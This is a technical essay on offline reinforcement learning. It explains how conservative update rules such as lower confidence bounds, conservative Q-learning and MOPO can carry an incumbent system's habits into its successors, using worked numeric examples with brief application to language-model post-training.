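# How conservative update rules lock in the behavior of whatever system generated the data

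## Learning from another system's decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of another system's decisions and their results, without running trials of its own. The other system may be human or machine. Typical sources are hospital records, logs of human driving and the click histories of recommendation services. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual reasons for relying on them: a hospital cannot run new experiments on past patients, and a car company cannot send a possibly unsafe driving program back onto the road to collect better data. Records are also easy to collect because, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, an organization can log its normal operations without changing how it makes decisions.

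But such records cover little beyond what the earlier system did. Most training methods handle the gaps cautiously, either by penalizing actions that the records rarely cover or by keeping the new program's behavior close to the old one's. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this conservatism the dominant design principle of the field. It prevents a serious kind of error, but it also tends to carry the earlier system's behavior into the new one. When this happens, and whether the behavior persists through repeated retraining, matters for any system that learns from a predecessor's records, from recommendation services to language models.

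### Policies, rewards and logs

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A doctor who prescribes one drug to nine in ten patients with a certain complaint and another to the rest is following a policy, even if no one has written it down. A *reward* is a number that scores the result of an action, such as 1 if a reader clicks on an article and 0 if not. The *incumbent policy* is the system whose decisions produced the training data; the literature mostly calls it the behavior policy or the logging policy. Each entry in its log records a situation, the action the incumbent took and the reward that followed.

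The log doesn't contain the reward that any other action would have brought. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) describes every action as having a potential reward, of which the data include only the one for the chosen action. If a news site shows a reader an article about football and she ignores it, the log doesn't show whether she would have opened one about the election.

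Logged data records feedback only on the choices the incumbent system made, unlike the labeled examples that most machine learning uses. If a photograph is labeled "cat", a programmer can mark every possible guess as right or wrong, including guesses that no program has yet made. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call logged data both biased and incomplete, because it over-represents the choices the incumbent favors and lacks feedback on the alternatives.

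Take an incumbent that has handled 10,000 requests, all of the same kind, in one of three ways. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Action | Times taken | Observed mean reward | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 990 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C | 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The true mean is the average that endless trials would approach. It does not appear in the log, so a program that learns from the log has only the counts and the observed means. C is by far the best action. Using it every time would earn 0.75 per request, compared with about 0.60 for the incumbent's mixture of actions, but the incumbent used C for only one request in a thousand.

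### Why the highest estimate misleads

The simplest way to learn from this log is to pick the action with the highest observed mean. Here that is C, which is the right answer, although its estimated mean is 0.05 too high. The result is partly lucky, because ten trials are too few to estimate a mean reliably. If each reward is either 0 or 1, an action with a true mean of 0.55, worse than A, would average 0.80 or more over ten trials about one time in ten. If the incumbent had tried twenty such actions ten times each, at least one would look that good about seven times in eight, and a learner that picks the highest mean would prefer it to both A and B.

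Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. The selection creates the bias, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is upward. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, adds that the forecast is inflated but the choice itself may still be good. For example, C is still the best action even though its estimate is too high.

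An inflated forecast can do damage on its own. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no method of assignment could beat a random one. They then tested a standard procedure, which fits a model to past placements and uses it both to choose new placements and to predict their results. It still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. The records don't show how a refugee would have fared in another city, so they can't be used to correct the model's errors. The researchers also found that 53 of 55 *Management Science* papers reporting gains from decisions of this general type relied on model-based evaluation.

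Choosing the action with the highest observed mean reward goes wrong when some actions have far more data than others. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 actions, each of which yields a reward of 0 or 1. The first action yields 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others does so with probability 0.01. The log contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. About ten of those single trials will yield 1, so those actions will have an observed mean of 1, compared with about 0.99 for the first action. A learner that picks the highest mean will therefore almost never pick the best action.

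The example's inventors concede that it looks contrived but argue that real tasks resemble it. A task with many situations allows far more policies than we can evaluate from any log. Most of these policies are bad, and some of the bad ones will look excellent by chance.

The same paper contains a bound on how much a learner can lose by trusting its estimates. It simplifies to this:

loss ≤ (true value of the best option − highest estimate) + largest overestimate

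For the thousand actions, the formula gives 0.99 − 1.00 + 0.99 = 0.98, which is exactly what the learner loses by choosing an action worth 0.01 over one worth 0.99. The formula also shows why overestimates and underestimates have different effects. An overestimate of any option, however obscure, raises the last term. An underestimate matters only if it lowers the highest estimate, so a learner can badly undervalue most of its options and still do well if its estimate of one good option is reasonably accurate.

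Errors grow further in tasks that involve a sequence of decisions, such as driving or a course of treatment, because the learner judges an action partly by its own estimate of the best next action's value. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that an error about a rarely taken action can then spread to the estimates for earlier steps. In *Offline reinforcement learning*, Kumar and Singh (2021) trained standard algorithms on fixed datasets and found that the estimated value of the learned policy reached about ten billion in some cases, while the true return was negative.

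Conservative rules are meant to prevent such failures. One family scores each action by its estimated value minus a penalty, which is larger when there is less data on the action. On the log with a thousand actions, such a rule almost always finds the good one, because the penalty keeps a single success from outweighing 10,000 trials. Another family leaves the estimates unchanged and limits how far the new policy can move from the incumbent's choices.

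In the case of A, B and C, nothing in the log distinguishes C, which really is good, from a mediocre action on a lucky streak. C's estimate is 0.18 higher than B's, so a rule that deducts over 0.18 more from C than from B will pass C over. Suppose the rule lowers C's estimate to 0.40 and leaves the other two unchanged. B's 0.62 is now the highest estimate, nothing is overestimated, and the bound is 0.75 − 0.62 = 0.13 per request, which equals the loss from choosing B instead of C. That is a small loss to accept for protection against losses like the 0.98 above if no later system learns from the new system's decisions. Often, though, those decisions become the next set of training data.

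### Inheritance, lock-in and amplification

An old habit can outlast the system that formed it in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

*Inheritance* means that a habit of the incumbent survives one update. Suppose a company uses a cautious rule to train a successor on the 10,000 requests, and the successor chooses B every time. The successor has lost the incumbent's preference for A but inherited its neglect of C.

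Inheriting the behavior recorded in the data need not be harmful. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reports that on many problems from D4RL, a common set of tests for offline reinforcement learning, training worked almost as well when the researchers replaced all the rewards with zeros or with their average. The algorithms stayed so close to the recorded actions that the rewards hardly mattered. If an expert supplied all the data, such an algorithm will act like the expert whatever the reward is, which is useful if the expert was good at the new system's intended task.

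*Lock-in* means that a habit survives repeated updates even though new evidence that could have been gathered with little loss of reward would have overturned it. The successor that always chooses B produces 10,000 new records, none of which concerns C. At the next update, the evidence on C is still the same ten trials, so the rule again does not select C, and this can continue indefinitely. The company could have sent 100 requests to C. If C had been worthless, the company would have lost 62 units of reward out of about 6,200, or one percent. Since C is in fact better, the trials would very probably have shown it.

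The word "affordable" limits what that definition covers. If a single trial of C could kill a patient, a hospital that keeps to the old treatment for decades is not locked in, however good C might have been. Ni and colleagues are referring to the affordable case when they describe an opportunity cost: once training has pushed an action's probability close to zero, later interaction may fail to raise it again, even where a few trials would have shown that the action was worthwhile.

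*Amplification* means that a habit grows stronger with each update. For example, an incumbent system might choose A for 90 percent of requests, its successor for 95 percent and the next system for 98 percent, even though A earns no more than before. Ni and colleagues describe a similar narrowing in language models, where the range of likely behaviors may shrink first when a model learns to imitate examples and again during reinforcement learning. Their illustration is a schematic drawing, not a measurement. Amplification doesn't always lead to lock-in, because a later batch of trials can reverse the trend. A habit can also be locked in without growing, as when the share of A stays at 90 percent for years and nobody runs the inexpensive test that would lower it.

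### The argument that conservatism leads to lock-in

The worry about conservative training rests on four premises, which use the term *coverage*. Coverage measures how often the data contain the actions that another policy, usually the best one, would take. In the log above, the best policy always takes C, but C is only 0.1% of the entries, so coverage is poor even though the log has 10,000 entries.

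1. Conservative rules favor actions that the data cover well.
2. The incumbent decided which actions the data cover.
3. The newly trained system decides which actions the next data cover.
4. The incumbent's habits are not the ones we want.

Steier writes that a pessimistic, or conservative, algorithm avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even when the true value there might be high. Jiang and Xie contrast this with the optimism of programs that learn by live trial and error, which leads them to try whatever they have the least data on. The logs record the incumbent system's decisions, so that system determined what they cover. A learner that cannot run trials cannot improve that coverage, and Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, notes that a fixed dataset sets a fundamental limit on the best policy an algorithm can learn.

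The premise about the next data applies the same reasoning one round later. Swaminathan and Joachims observe that companies usually compare candidate systems by deploying each for a while, and each candidate then gathers data according to its own choices. A system that never takes C therefore gathers no data on C. Unlike the others, the last premise is a judgment about what the incumbent did, and no fact about training could establish it.

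Together, the four premises imply that the incumbent's habits persist through retraining. The incumbent's log consists mostly of the actions it chose most often, and cautious training steers the successor toward them. The successor then produces a similar log, so the same gap remains in the data and retraining does not correct a bad habit. This persistence counts as lock-in only if it could also have been avoided with acceptable trade-offs, which the premises do not guarantee.

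Each premise can also fail. A conservative rule may still choose a rarely tried action if its deduction is small or the action's short record is good enough. The incumbent may have chosen partly at random, leaving a decent record of every action. A company may set aside some requests for trials, regardless of what its new system would have done with them. And the incumbent may have been an excellent doctor whose habits the hospital hopes to keep.

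## Support and coverage: what the records can and cannot show

How strongly a log ties a successor to the incumbent depends on what the log contains about the alternatives. Two properties matter here, support and coverage, and they are easy to confuse. The *support* of a policy in a given situation is the set of actions the policy has a nonzero probability of taking. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) say that a logging policy has full support for another policy if, in every situation, it might take every action the other might take. An action is either in the support or outside it, whereas coverage is a matter of degree.

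In the example of the 10,000 requests, C is in the incumbent's support but has poor coverage. If each reward is 0 or 1, the 95 percent confidence interval for C's mean reward, based on ten trials, runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, while the interval for A, based on 9,000 trials, runs from 0.59 to 0.61.

Support is a property of the policy, so the log shows it only in part. If the incumbent takes an action once in 10,000 requests on average, that action will be missing from about 37 percent of logs that are 10,000 requests long. Someone who has only the log can't tell such an action from one the incumbent never takes. Gaps of both kinds are common in practice. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a service with a large catalog of films or music may give only a small percentage of its items any chance of being recommended.

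### The concentrability coefficient

Theorists measure coverage with a number called the *concentrability coefficient*. It compares the data with a target policy, meaning the policy that someone wants to learn or assess:

coefficient = the largest value, over all actions, of (target policy's frequency ÷ frequency in the data)

In tasks with several situations, the comparison covers every pair of situation and action, and the frequencies also depend on how often each policy reaches the situation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if there is one situation and the target always takes the same action, the coefficient is 1 divided by that action's share of the data. The table applies the formula to the running example, with a fourth action, D, that the incumbent never takes.

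| Target policy | Largest ratio | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent's own mixture | 1 for each action | 1 |
| Always A | 1 ÷ 0.9 | about 1.1 |
| Always B | 1 ÷ 0.099 | about 10 |
| A half the time, C half the time | 0.5 ÷ 0.001 | 500 |
| Always C | 1 ÷ 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Always D | 1 ÷ 0 | infinite |

Dividing the number of records in the log by the coefficient gives the number that bear on the target. For "always C", that is 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or ten records.

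No algorithm can get around this shortage. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, proved a lower limit on expected loss for choices among actions in a single situation. If the best action's coefficient is 2 or more, every algorithm has some problem on which its expected loss is at least about √(coefficient ÷ number of records), up to a constant factor and a ceiling of about 1. For C that comes to √(1,000 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.32 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Cutting this limit to a tenth would take a hundred times as many records, or a million in all.

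When the coefficient is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the log. A learner can then pick the most common action, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the expected loss of this method shrinks exponentially as the log grows. But the method works only for someone who already knows that the incumbent usually chose well. In the running example, it picks A.

### Covering one policy or all of them

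*Single-policy coverage* means that the coefficient is finite, and preferably small, for one policy, usually the best. *All-policy coverage* means that it stays below some limit for every policy the learner might choose. Buckman and colleagues devised a log with a thousand actions in which the good action fills 10,000 of 10,999 entries. Its coefficient is 1.1, so single-policy coverage is very good. Each of the other actions has a coefficient of 10,999, so all-policy coverage is very poor.

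A learner that picks the action with the highest observed mean needs all-policy coverage, because one overestimated action can mislead it. A longer log doesn't necessarily help. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for any log length of 500 entries or more, there is a problem in which the best action has a coefficient of at most 1.1 and this learner still loses almost 0.3 on average. Pessimistic rules can work with only single-policy coverage, which is a large part of their appeal.

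All-policy coverage is often out of reach. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree of decisions in which every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million sequences, and no dataset can bring the all-policy coefficient below that number. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the usual assumptions by strength and describes single-policy coverage as arguably the weakest that still allows a learner to estimate the best achievable value accurately.

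However, nobody can check the weaker assumption. The company can calculate the coefficient for "always C", but it doesn't know that C is the best action. If A were best, the relevant coefficient would be 1.1 instead of 1,000, and the log could look the same. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore call the log's coverage of the best policy an untestable assumption.

### Actions outside the support

The incumbent never takes D, so the log contains no information about D's mean, however long it grows. Suppose D's true mean is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the company has enough records to know the means of A, B and C exactly. The log would look the same in both cases, so any rule for turning logs into decisions must choose D with the same probability, p, in both.

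- If D is worth 0.9, the rule loses at least 0.15 whenever it passes D over for C, or 0.15 × (1 − p) on average.
- If D is worth 0.1, the rule loses 0.65 whenever it chooses D, or 0.65 × p on average.

The larger of these losses is smallest, at 0.12, when p is about 0.19. No rule can guarantee a smaller loss, and more records of A, B and C would not change the calculation. Steier's general result is that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite. This can only mean improvement toward the best policy, because enough records still let us tell which of A, B and C is best.

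### What similar actions can add

The further assumptions usually concern similarity. If D resembles actions that the incumbent did take, their rewards may indicate what D would earn.

A shop has offered its customers either no discount or 10 percent, equally often, and is considering 20 percent. The coefficient for "always 20 percent" is infinite. But if average profit changes in a straight line with the discount, the records can help predict profit at 20 percent, because two points determine a line. For such cases, Jiang and Xie describe a coefficient that measures how well the data cover the features of an action, here the size of the discount, instead of the action itself. Their formula gives 10 for a discount of 20 percent and 26 for one of 30 percent. For 5 percent, which lies between the two tested discounts, it gives 1. Untried actions close to the tested ones therefore take little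 data to assess, and the amount needed grows with distance.

The prediction for a 20 percent discount assumes that sales follow a straight line as the discount grows. Customers might ignore small discounts and respond only above 15 percent, or they might take a large discount as a sign of poor quality. The shop's records can't rule out either, since curves of both kinds can pass through the two tested points. More sales records at 0 and 10 percent would make the prediction more precise but no more likely to be right. Sachdeva and colleagues analyze methods that fill in estimated rewards for untried actions, and find that the result is only as good as the estimates. They add that models of reward often fit real data poorly.

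For tasks with many steps, Jiang and Xie recount a known result in which a standard method for estimating values diverges even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true values exactly. The method builds each estimate on the one before, so the model must also be able to represent the intermediate estimates. A more flexible model can make the problem worse, because it allows more intermediate estimates that the next step may fail to represent.

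### Testing a new policy on old records

A company may hope to settle the matter by testing a new policy on the old log before deploying it. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The classic method, *inverse propensity weighting*, uses the probability with which the incumbent chose each recorded action, called its propensity. It multiplies each reward by a weight and then averages over the whole log:

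weight = target policy's probability of the action ÷ incumbent's probability of the action

The weights count the incumbent's rarer actions more heavily, to correct for how often it took each one. If the incumbent has full support for the target policy, the estimate is correct on average over many possible logs.

To evaluate "always C", the method gives weight 0 to every record of A and B. Each of the ten records of C has weight 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000. Eight of them have a reward of 1, so the estimate is 8 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.80. One more failure among the ten would have lowered the estimate to 0.70. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.35, although no true mean can exceed 1. For "always A", each record of A has a weight of only 1.1, and the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.61.

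If a log has too few records of C to justify recommending it, it also has too few to show that C is safe. A company that requires that proof from old records before trying C will wait indefinitely unless someone adds new records of C.

Common corrections to the estimate don't add the missing evidence. One divides by the sum of the weights, which rules out impossible estimates such as 1.35 but still relies on ten trials. Another caps the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. With a cap of 100, the estimate for "always C" falls from 0.80 to 0.08, so the best action looks like the worst.

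Actions outside the support cause an error that no amount of data removes. They never appear in the log, so they add nothing to the weighted sum, and the method in effect gives them a reward of zero. This is cautious if rewards run from 0 to 1, where zero is the worst possible score, but reckless if they run from −1 to 0, where zero is the best. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example of a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy gives 60 percent of its probability to actions that the incumbent never took, and each of those earns −1, the method leaves out −0.6 and scores the two policies equally. Training on these estimates may then select the bad policy.

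### Decisions in sequence

In a task with many steps, the weights multiply. Suppose the incumbent chooses among A, B and C with the same probabilities at each of 20 steps. The combined weight is about 8 for always choosing A and 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for always choosing C. Only policies that stay close to the incumbent keep manageable weights. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon and show that it results partly from the method. If many histories lead to the same situation, a learner can estimate the value of each action there and combine the results. It then needs records of each relevant pair of situation and action, but not of whole sequences.

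But a log may lack even those. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many episodes, or complete runs of a task, a learner needs if someone must fix the logging policy in advance and cannot adjust it as results come in. Even with the best such policy, the number in the worst case is at least on the order of

(number of actions)^m ÷ ε²

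where ε is the tolerated loss and m is either the number of steps or the number of situations minus one, whichever is smaller.

The proof adapts a puzzle called the combination lock. In a simple version, the learner chooses between two actions at each step, one of which moves it forward while the other ends the attempt. It earns a reward only if it makes 20 correct choices in a row. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. A learner that can react to results needs at most 40 attempts, because it can repeat the choices that worked and test both options at the next step.

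Xiao and colleagues show that passive learning needs the least data when the logging policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and that any preference among actions raises the requirement. If the logging policy chooses one action 90 percent of the time at every step, and the lock always needs the other, a success occurs once in 10²⁰ attempts, compared with once in a million under uniform choice. Even when the logging policy is already close to the best, halving its remaining shortfall can still take exponentially many episodes.

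These are worst-case results. The requirement stays moderate if the task has few steps or few situations, and real tasks rarely make all their reward depend on a single sequence. But success on standard tests is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Xiao and colleagues observe that the promising results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic.

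### What a language model can reach

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the softmax function turns the model's scores into probabilities, all above zero. Every possible text is therefore formally in the model's support, and no answer has an infinite coefficient.

This *nominal support* means little in practice. If a particular answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will produce that exact answer about once in 1.4 billion attempts. The *practical support* is the set of answers that appear in the number of samples someone can feasibly draw.

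Two recent papers give precise measures of coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the model's probability of giving a best possible response. For a single prompt, this is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce such a response. It is also the coefficient from the running example, with the model in place of the incumbent. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fixes a budget of N samples and measures how often a good response is at least N times less likely under the model than under the target policy.

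The two measures can differ widely. Suppose that each of 100 prompts has one right answer, which the model finds in half its attempts on 99 of them and once in a million attempts on the last. The average number of attempts needed is then about 10,000, almost entirely because of the last prompt. By the measure that Chen and colleagues use, only 1 percent of the prompts are out of reach with a budget of 1,000 samples.

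Practical support matters for training because many methods learn only from what the model produces. Huang and colleagues note that if a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0, a basic reinforcement learning method changes nothing unless the batch of samples contains a correct response. If the model produces a correct answer once in a million attempts, a batch of 1,000 has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that had first learned the correct derivation for a problem reached about 85 percent exact matches after reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near 10 percent because it rarely sampled the full chain of reasoning.

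A large sampling budget can also overstate what a model can do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when there are few possible answers, heavy sampling eventually produces correct ones by accident. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing finds it within 1,000 attempts about 63 percent of the time. The model's practical support then includes the right number but may not include a sound way of deriving it.

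## Pessimism: marking down what is uncertain

Pessimism means subtracting more from an action's estimated value the less data there is on that action, so that the true value is probably higher than the resulting score.

### The lower confidence bound

The most common pessimistic score is the *lower confidence bound*. It is based on Hoeffding's inequality: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the observed mean of n independent trials exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

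Suppose a company has k actions to score and accepts a total risk of δ that any score will be higher than the action's true mean. It can allot δ/k of that risk to each action. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ/k and solving for t gives the deduction:

lower bound = observed mean − √(ln(k/δ) ÷ 2n)

Quadrupling the number of trials halves the deduction. For the log of 10,000 requests, with three actions and a risk of 5 percent, ln(k/δ) is about 4.09. The table also gives the upper bound, which adds the amount that the lower bound deducts.

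| Action | Trials | Observed mean | Deduction | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.585 | 0.615 |
| B | 990 | 0.62 | 0.045 | 0.575 | 0.665 |
| C | 10 | 0.80 | 0.452 | 0.348 | 1 (the maximum) |

A has the highest lower bound, while C has the highest observed mean and upper bound. A successor trained on the lower bound would therefore choose A every time, up from 90 percent under the incumbent. It would earn 0.600 per request, slightly less than the incumbent's 0.602 and well below the 0.75 that C would earn.

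No results from C's ten trials could have changed this choice. If all ten had earned the full reward of 1, C's lower bound would have been 0.548, still below A's. Even with perfect results, an action needs at least 12 trials to beat A. If C's observed mean settles at its true value of 0.75, C needs 76 trials.

The log would eventually include those trials if the incumbent stayed in service. If it keeps choosing in the same proportions and the observed means match the true ones, the pessimistic choice changes from A to B at about 23,000 requests and from B to C at about 98,000. But if the successor that always takes A replaces the incumbent, the counts for B and C stay at 990 and 10, while A's lower bound keeps rising toward 0.60, which raises the number of trials C needs from 76 to 91.

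### What the deduction buys

Pessimism can cause such losses, but it also limits their size. If every observed mean is within its deduction of the true mean, as in this log, the chosen action falls short of any alternative by at most twice that alternative's deduction. The chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the alternative's lower bound, and that bound is below the alternative's true mean by at most twice its deduction.

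In the running example, this limits the loss to 0.03 compared with A, 0.09 compared with B and 0.90 compared with C. The limit for C is nearly useless, but the limits for A and B hold however little anyone knows about C.

The guarantee means that a pessimistic learner does more than copy the incumbent. It will do nearly as well as the best option that the log covers well, even if the incumbent seldom chose that option. Suppose an incumbent took an action worth 0.40 in 9,000 cases and one worth 0.60 in 1,000 cases, averaging 0.42. The lower bounds would be about 0.39 and 0.56, so a pessimistic successor would always take the better action and earn 0.60.

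Only the differences between deductions affect the choice. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large constant from every estimate would make them all safely low without changing the choice.

### Decisions in several steps

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the method to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty at each step.

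A hypothetical clinic treats an illness with an operation and then a drug. Operation P leaves 80 percent of patients stable, and operation Q leaves 40 percent stable. Drug R cures 50 percent of stable patients, and drug S cures 90 percent. Unstable patients never recover. One surgeon has treated 1,000 patients with P and R, curing 40 percent. Another has treated 1,000 with Q and S, curing 36 percent. No patient has had P followed by S.

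The algorithm first scores the drugs, using the same formula as before but now for four actions. S scores 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83 and R scores 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the algorithm selects S and gives the stable condition a value of 0.83. It then scores the operations. P leads to the stable condition 80 percent of the time, which is worth 0.80 × 0.83 = 0.66, and subtracting 0.05 for P's own record leaves 0.61. Q scores 0.28. The algorithm therefore recommends P followed by S, which would actually cure 72 percent of patients.

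Combining parts of different recorded sequences in this way is called *stitching*. It lets a cautious learner do far better than anyone in the data while making only choices that have a good record. It works only if the description of each situation includes everything that matters. If P causes some hidden damage that makes S dangerous, the clinic's records don't show it, and neither deduction reflects it.

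Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the expected total of the deductions along the best policy's path. In the clinic, that total is P's deduction plus 80 percent of S's, because 80 percent of cases reach S, so the limit is about 0.21. Poor data on other policies doesn't affect this limit. Of the two sources of loss they describe, the deduction eliminates *spurious correlation*, which is essentially the optimizer's curse. The other, *intrinsic uncertainty*, comes from poor data on the best policy, and no algorithm can remove it.

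They also note that programs learning by live trial and error often add this same term to their estimates as a bonus, rather than deducting it. Such a program would try C first, while a pessimistic one would choose it last.

### Conservative Q-learning

When situations are camera images or actions are continuous movements of a robot arm, a learner can't count trials of every action in every situation, so it relies on a neural network to estimate each action's value, usually called its Q-value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) builds the deduction into the training of that network. Besides fitting the recorded results, the training lowers the estimated values of actions that the new policy favors and raises those of actions in the data. The adjustments cancel out when the new policy agrees with the one that generated the data.

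For a choice with one step, the effect on each action has a simple form:

deduction = α × (new policy's probability of the action ÷ incumbent's probability − 1)

Here α sets the strength of the rule, and the ratio is the one in the concentrability coefficient. With α at 0.01, the policy "always A" scores 0.60 − 0.001, or 0.599, and "always B" scores 0.529. "Always C" has a ratio of 1,000, so its deduction is 9.99 and its score is about −9.2.

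Unlike the lower confidence bound, this deduction depends on the proportions in the log, not its length. A log of a million requests with the same proportions would produce the same scores as one of 10,000, even though it would contain 1,000 trials of C, enough for the lower bound to choose C. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues show that a longer log allows a smaller α, but whoever runs the training has to lower it. Buckman and colleagues therefore class conservative Q-learning with the methods that keep a policy near the incumbent.

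*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested conservative Q-learning on two simulated movement tasks, with data that mixed expert and random behavior. Performance fell as the random share grew. This fits the formula, because the total deduction disappears only if the new policy matches the recorded mixture, including the random actions.

The method is also milder than it might be because its guarantee covers only the new policy's average value in each situation, so estimates for individual actions can still be too high. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a lower bound on every action would have reduced the estimates more than necessary. On many standard tests, their method earned two to five times the reward of earlier methods.

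### Penalizing a learned model

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use the records to train a model that predicts what will happen after each action. The new policy then practices in this simulation. The danger is that it will learn to exploit the simulation's errors, so the training penalizes uncertain predictions:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty of the prediction

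If the uncertainty figure is always at least as large as the model's error, and λ is large enough, a policy's adjusted total never exceeds the total it would really earn. Increasing the adjusted total therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the real total.

MOPO is meant to let a policy leave the region covered by the incumbent's data when the likely gain outweighs the risk. Yu and colleagues want this because the recorded behavior is usually not the best available and the new system may have a different task from the old one. A related method, MOReL, ends a simulated run as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO instead applies a gradual penalty, which allows a policy to take a few uncertain steps and then return to states the data covers.

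But the guarantee needs an uncertainty figure that nobody can calculate exactly. In practice, programmers train several models and use the spread the models predict or how much they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the aim is to measure uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, not from chance events in the environment. Models trained on the same records can agree on the same error, which makes the penalty too small. Buckman and colleagues object that there is no good theoretical justification for measuring uncertainty with such groups of models.

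The penalty can also be too large, or large in the wrong places. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain expert behavior. The approach is still used, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to train policies for real robots.

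### One worst case for the whole policy

Separate deductions for uncertainty can add up to a worst case that could never occur. Suppose a shop knows that it makes a profit of 100 a day with a discount of 5 percent, and that profit changes in a straight line with the discount. It doesn't know the slope, which could be anywhere from −2 to +2 for each percentage point. It considers alternating daily between a discount of 20 percent and a price increase of 10 percent. The lowest possible profit is 70 on each kind of day, so separate deductions give the plan an average of 70. However, no single line gives a profit of 70 on both kinds of day. A slope that lowers profit to 70 on discount days raises it to 130 on the other days, and the plan averages 100 whatever the slope.

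Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to tasks with many steps in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each policy, their method collects every value estimate that fits the data and is consistent from one step to the next. It scores the policy by the lowest total value that any of these estimates gives at the start of the task, then selects the policy with the highest score. They argue that too much pessimism can do as much damage as too little, because it rules out good policies.

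Their method competes with any policy that the data cover, and its possible shortfall against the incumbent shrinks as the log grows. It also needs fewer records than the algorithm of Jin and colleagues in some tasks where values depend on a list of features. But it takes more computation, because the exact method would have to evaluate every policy separately. Xie and colleagues offer a practical version, but halving its guaranteed error can take 32 times as many records, compared with four times for the exact method.

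Bellman-consistent pessimism reduces deductions that contradict one another, so it does not reduce the deduction for an isolated, rarely tried action like C. The value of C has no link to the values of A and B, so a low estimate for C is compatible with everything else in the log.

### When pessimism beats imitation

Imitation, also called behavioral cloning, trains a program to copy the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. It is the natural baseline for pessimistic methods, because a method that did no better would only reproduce the incumbent's behavior with more effort. In the clinic, a program that copied both surgeons equally would cure 38 percent of patients. If it copied only the treatments that ended in a cure, it would cure about 42 percent, well below the 72 percent possible with stitching.

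Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two in theory and in experiments. For tasks whose total reward is at most 1, they derive these limits on the loss, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

- imitation: (coefficient − 1) × steps ÷ 2 + situations × steps ÷ records
- pessimism: √(coefficient × situations × steps ÷ records) + coefficient × situations × steps ÷ records

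The concentrability coefficient of the best policy is 1 if the incumbent was perfect. In that case, for a task with 100 situations and 50 steps and a log of a million records, the limits are 0.005 for imitation and 0.076 for pessimism. If the coefficient is 1.01, imitation's limit rises to 0.255, while pessimism's hardly changes. At that coefficient, more records won't bring imitation's limit below 0.25, because its first term doesn't depend on the number of records.

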